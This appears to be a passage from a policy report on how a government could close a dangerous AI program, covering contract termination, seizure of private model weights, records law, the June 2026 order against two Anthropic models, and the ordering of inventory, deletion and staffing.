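The government can end most of its contracts without claiming the contractor is at fault. For fixed-price work, the standard terms are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012). After the official in charge of the contract sends a notice, the contractor must stop work, end its subcontracts and protect any property in which the government has an interest. It then delivers finished and unfinished work as the official directs, and tries to sell what the government does not want. It has 120 days to list the leftover property and a year to submit its bill.

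The contractor recovers its reasonable costs and usually some profit, but no more than the contract price. If it would have lost money by finishing the work, it bears part of that loss. Suppose a contractor has spent $600 million on a $1 billion contract and would have needed another $600 million to finish. The work would have cost $1.2 billion, so the government pays 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83%, of the costs so far, which is $500 million.

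These terms suit tanks and office buildings but would work badly for a dangerous model. An employee could copy the weights thousands of times in the 120 days allowed for the inventory. Ending every subcontract immediately would dismiss the cloud and backup companies whose logs show where copies went. Because the sale proceeds reduce the government's bill, officials have a reason to sell early. The official can direct the contractor to act differently on each point, but has to know to do so when sending the notice.

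Officials normally offer surplus equipment that the government already owns to other federal agencies, then to states and some nonprofits, and then to the public. Destroying it usually requires a written finding that it has no commercial value or would cost more to keep than its sale would bring in. A cluster of working AI chips would meet neither condition, so a government that wanted to shred the chips would need a security exception or a new law.

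### Taking or destroying a private model

Ending a contract doesn't affect a model that a company built with its own money. The Fifth Amendment allows the federal government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by this amendment, and unpublished weights are a valuable trade secret. The government also needs legal authority to seize the weights. In 1952 the Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War without such authority.

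Just compensation normally means the market price, but leading laboratories do not sell the weights of their best models. The weights could instead be valued at the cost of retraining the model. The 145-day run in the earlier example used 348 million chip-hours, which would cost about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. A company that expected the model to bring in several times that much would demand more.

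A government might avoid paying compensation for a model if it could show that the model was a public danger. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia order landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying them what the trees were worth. That ruling helps the government, but a company would reply that the cedars were infecting nearby orchards, while its model was on a guarded server and had harmed nobody. No court has decided such a case involving an AI model.

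### What the June 2026 order did

A government can stop people from using a private model much faster than it can settle who owns it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and also covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

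Officials feared hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards, while Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In the June 26 letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, the commerce secretary reserved the right to change the requirements again.

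The order restricted transfers of the model weights but did not require Anthropic to delete, surrender or move them. The company could restore the service as soon as the controls ended. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter required a licence to send the models themselves abroad or to release them to foreigners. Anthropic would therefore have needed permission to ship the weights to another country, and probably to let a foreign employee handle them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the clearest case for export control because they are the technology itself.

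The legal basis for blocking ordinary users was weaker. A customer who types a question receives an answer but not the weights, and a lawsuit filed on June 23 argued that this is not an export.

In a closure, an order like this could keep weights inside the country while officials settled who owned them. But Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could shut out foreign researchers whom a company needs to fix its model. Those researchers may also know where the copies are, so a closure order would need to include licences for them from the first day.

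### Public records and evidence

Even a government that owns the weights may not be free to delete them. On August 21, 2026, the acting chief records officer sent agencies the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. It lists "algorithms, models, or code" written by or for an agency as likely to be federal records. The guidance does not mention weights by name, but without them a model would be only a design. Commercial products such as ChatGPT are not records unless the agency or its contractor has significantly modified them.

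An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Existing schedules cover in-house software, test results and access logs. No general schedule covers datasets kept only for training, so an agency needs its own schedule before it can delete them. A schedule could allow staff to destroy the weights soon after cancellation but keep their fingerprint, test results and access logs for decades.

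An emergency rule also lets the national archivist eliminate a record immediately if the archivist and the head of an agency agree that it is a continuing menace to life or property. The regulations mention decaying nitrate film, which can catch fire. The wording might also cover a model that helps people design pathogens, but nobody is known to have tried applying it to software.

Anyone who reasonably expects to go to court must also preserve relevant evidence, a separate duty that the guidance does not address, according to Fischer's (2026) accompanying note. If a party destroys evidence on purpose, a judge can tell the jury to assume it was unfavorable to that party. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing news publishers' copyright claims ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A cancelled program could face similar claims over its training data, as well as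 claims from contractors. Contractors must themselves keep records of the cancelled work for three years after the final settlement.

Government lawyers should ask the court early for permission to delete the file. They can offer the court one sealed copy, let both sides' experts test it on an isolated machine, and request a date after which staff may delete it. If they wait for someone to object, they may have to choose between defying a judge and keeping a dangerous file for as long as the case lasts.

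### The order of work

The steps of a closure depend on each other, so their order matters. A program with one large cluster could carry them out as follows.

1. Stop the jobs and the copying, within hours. Operators halt training, close outgoing network links and suspend every account that can export files. They switch off automatic backups, which make new copies, and the automatic deletion of old logs, which investigators will need. Failed drives stay in the building. All this should happen before the public announcement, because an employee who hears the news first has time to take a copy.
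2. Sign up the staff who know where the copies are, on the same day. These are mostly storage engineers, backup operators and contractors' technicians, not the best-known researchers. Their new contracts should last until the whole closure is finished.
3. Make the inventory, over several weeks. Staff list every model, checkpoint, drive and chip, then compare the list with purchase records, logs and separate interviews. Inspectors, if there are any, take part from the beginning.
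4. Settle the fate of the weights. Archivists, courts, safety researchers and any foreign partners state what they need, and a named official decides by a fixed date. Until then, one checked copy stays offline under guard.
5. Erase every other copy and test the machines. If the decision is to delete everything, the guarded copy goes last, once nobody needs it to recognise altered versions.
6. Release the chips, buildings and people. The storage engineers leave at the very end, since they may have to explain a drive that turns up late.

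American employment law makes the first step more urgent. Private employers with at least 100 workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so a contractor's staff may know about the closure for two months while they still have work to do.

### When the staff leave first

In February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed some of the staff who oversee US nuclear weapons. News agencies counted up to 350 dismissals, although the department said fewer than 50. Managers tried to bring most of the staff back within days but had trouble reaching some of them, because they had already lost their work email. Rehiring could be harder after an AI program is cancelled. The nuclear staff were easy to identify and wanted their jobs, while an AI engineer who has joined a rival laboratory may not reply.

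A few departures can leave the inventory incomplete. Suppose five engineers each know of one uncatalogued copy, and each has a 30% chance of leaving before anyone interviews them. The chance that all five stay long enough to be interviewed is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If retention pay cuts each engineer's risk of leaving to 2%, that chance rises to 90%.

### When the chips go first

From 2015, the bank Morgan Stanley paid a moving company with no experience of destroying data to dispose of thousands of hard drives and servers. The company resold many of them, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' details still readable, although nobody involved was trying to steal anything. The bank recovered only a small share of the devices and in 2022 agreed to pay a $35 million penalty. An AI server sold in the same way could have a full copy of the model's weights on its drive.

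Selling the servers early also removes evidence. Inspectors can no longer match drives to purchase records once the servers belong to dozens of buyers, and the program may have no machine left that can run the model for a court.

There is still a financial reason to sell early, because chips lose value over time. If the price of used chips falls by 30% a year, a cluster that cost $2.5 billion loses roughly $210 million of its value in three months. Keeping 50 engineers for half a year at $1 million a year each costs only $25 million. A finance ministry that wants to save money should therefore try to shorten the inventory, and the best way is to start it before the program is cancelled.

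### Planning the end before the start

Nuclear power companies have to plan how they will pay for closure. In the United States, a company that wants to run a power reactor must show that it will have enough money to dismantle it, usually by paying into a trust fund that it does not control. Within two years of permanently shutting the reactor down, it must send regulators a schedule and a cost estimate. Britain goes further for new nuclear power stations, with a 2008 law that requires the government to approve a funded dismantling plan before the main construction begins.

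Britain made the rule after learning from its early reactors and weapons-related plants, which had no separate fund for decommissioning. In 2005 a new public body, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, took over the sites. Taxpayers now pay most of a bill that the authority estimates at more than £100 billion.

Some governments have begun to ask for similar planning for AI, on a much smaller scale. In *Statement 40*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies to write a plan for decommissioning an AI system, including which components they will shut down, reuse or repurpose, and why. Agencies must also study the effects on their work, comply with the national archives' rules, and tell staff, partners and users in advance. The rule is meant for systems such as a benefits office's chatbot. Telling everyone the schedule would be a mistake for a dangerous model, and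 the statement doesn't cover theft of weights or how to prove the closure to outsiders.

American agencies have had less guidance. A post on the blog site GovLoop argues that almost nobody plans for the end of a government AI system, and recommends that contracts include exit terms and "model escrow", in which a third party keeps a copy of the model. Escrow protects an agency if its supplier goes bankrupt, but it also means one more organization has the model, so a frontier program should use it only if the escrow company must delete its copy on request.

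A plan for a national program could extend the Australian rule in this way:

| Part of the plan | What the government sets up before training | How it helps at closure |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Contracts that name the weights, checkpoints and data, and give the state a right to order deletion | Officials need not go to court first |
| Register | A running list of models, copies, drives and chips | The inventory takes days instead of weeks |
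| Technical limits | Encrypted weights, few sites and recorders on outgoing cables | Fewer copies exist, and their movements are on record |
| Records | An approved schedule for weights and training data | Staff can delete them lawfully |
| People | Retention terms in the contracts of key staff | The engineers stay for the search |
| Money | A fund outside the program's control | Nobody has to sell chips to pay for the closure |
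| Authority | A named closing agency and official | Work starts on the first day |

The fund would not have to be large. In the example above, the engineers and the three-month loss on the chips come to about $235 million, a little over 9% of what the chips cost. Inspectors, guards and legal claims would add to that, and compensation for a private company's model could exceed all the rest.

The program can also rehearse the search for copies. A security team could hide 20 harmless dummy files in the places where real copies tend to collect, then ask the closing agency to find them. If the searchers find 19, their success rate is about 95%, and with 200 real copies they should expect to miss around ten. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the hiding places match those of real copies, but ministers could use it to judge how much to trust an inventory before they had to rely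 on one.

### Who should run the closure

The program's own agency knows the systems best and can start immediately, but it is also the most likely to keep something back. South Africa put the head of its atomic energy corporation in charge of planning the dismantling of its nuclear bombs, and the work went well, but outsiders doubted the result for years. The CIA's shellfish toxin survived an order to destroy it because the people who had to carry out the order valued the toxin.

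An intelligence or defence agency could guard the weights better than most organizations, but it has its own uses for a powerful model. A contractor would have the skills and might be the cheapest choice, as at Rocky Flats, where bonuses for finishing early helped to cut decades from the cleanup. Bonuses for speed would be risky here because a hurried search could miss copies of the weights, which investigators could not measure afterwards as they can plutonium left in soil.

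A separate authority, like Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, has no stake in protecting the program, but its staff would be unfamiliar with the cluster. The best arrangement is probably to give such an authority the power to decide and lend it the program's engineers until the closure is complete. The government could set it up in the program's first year, with a small staff to maintain the register and run the rehearsals. Those staff may also grow attached to the program, so an outsider, such as a parliamentary auditor, should check their work.

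### Whether a plan would survive a crisis

A government can ignore its own plan even when the money for it has been set aside. In 1982 the US Congress made nuclear power companies pay for a national disposal site and promised that the government would start taking their used fuel by January 1998. The companies paid, and the fund grew to more than $40 billion. The government still has no site, and it has paid the companies over $10 billion in damages for missing the deadline.

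A crisis could make an AI program harder to close. If a government cancelled its program because of a sudden threat from a rival, generals might argue for delaying the deletion of its best model. A new cabinet could also repeal the law that created the closing authority. The register is a security risk too, because a spy who stole it would know where every copy was.

These objections apply mainly to promises about what officials will do later. Measures that the program has already carried out are harder to abandon. If engineers encrypted the weights from the first day and kept them at only two sites, there are fewer copies to find even if ministers ignore the plan. The money should go to those measures first. The register should be as well guarded as the weights.

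Planning for closure early is also politically difficult, because ministers who are asking parliament for billions to build an AI program will not want to discuss how it might end, and rivals could read a detailed closure plan as a sign of doubt. But the contracts are much easier to change before training starts. A company that wants the government's money and chips may then agree to delete the model's weights on request, whereas it has a strong reason to refuse once it owns a model worth billions.
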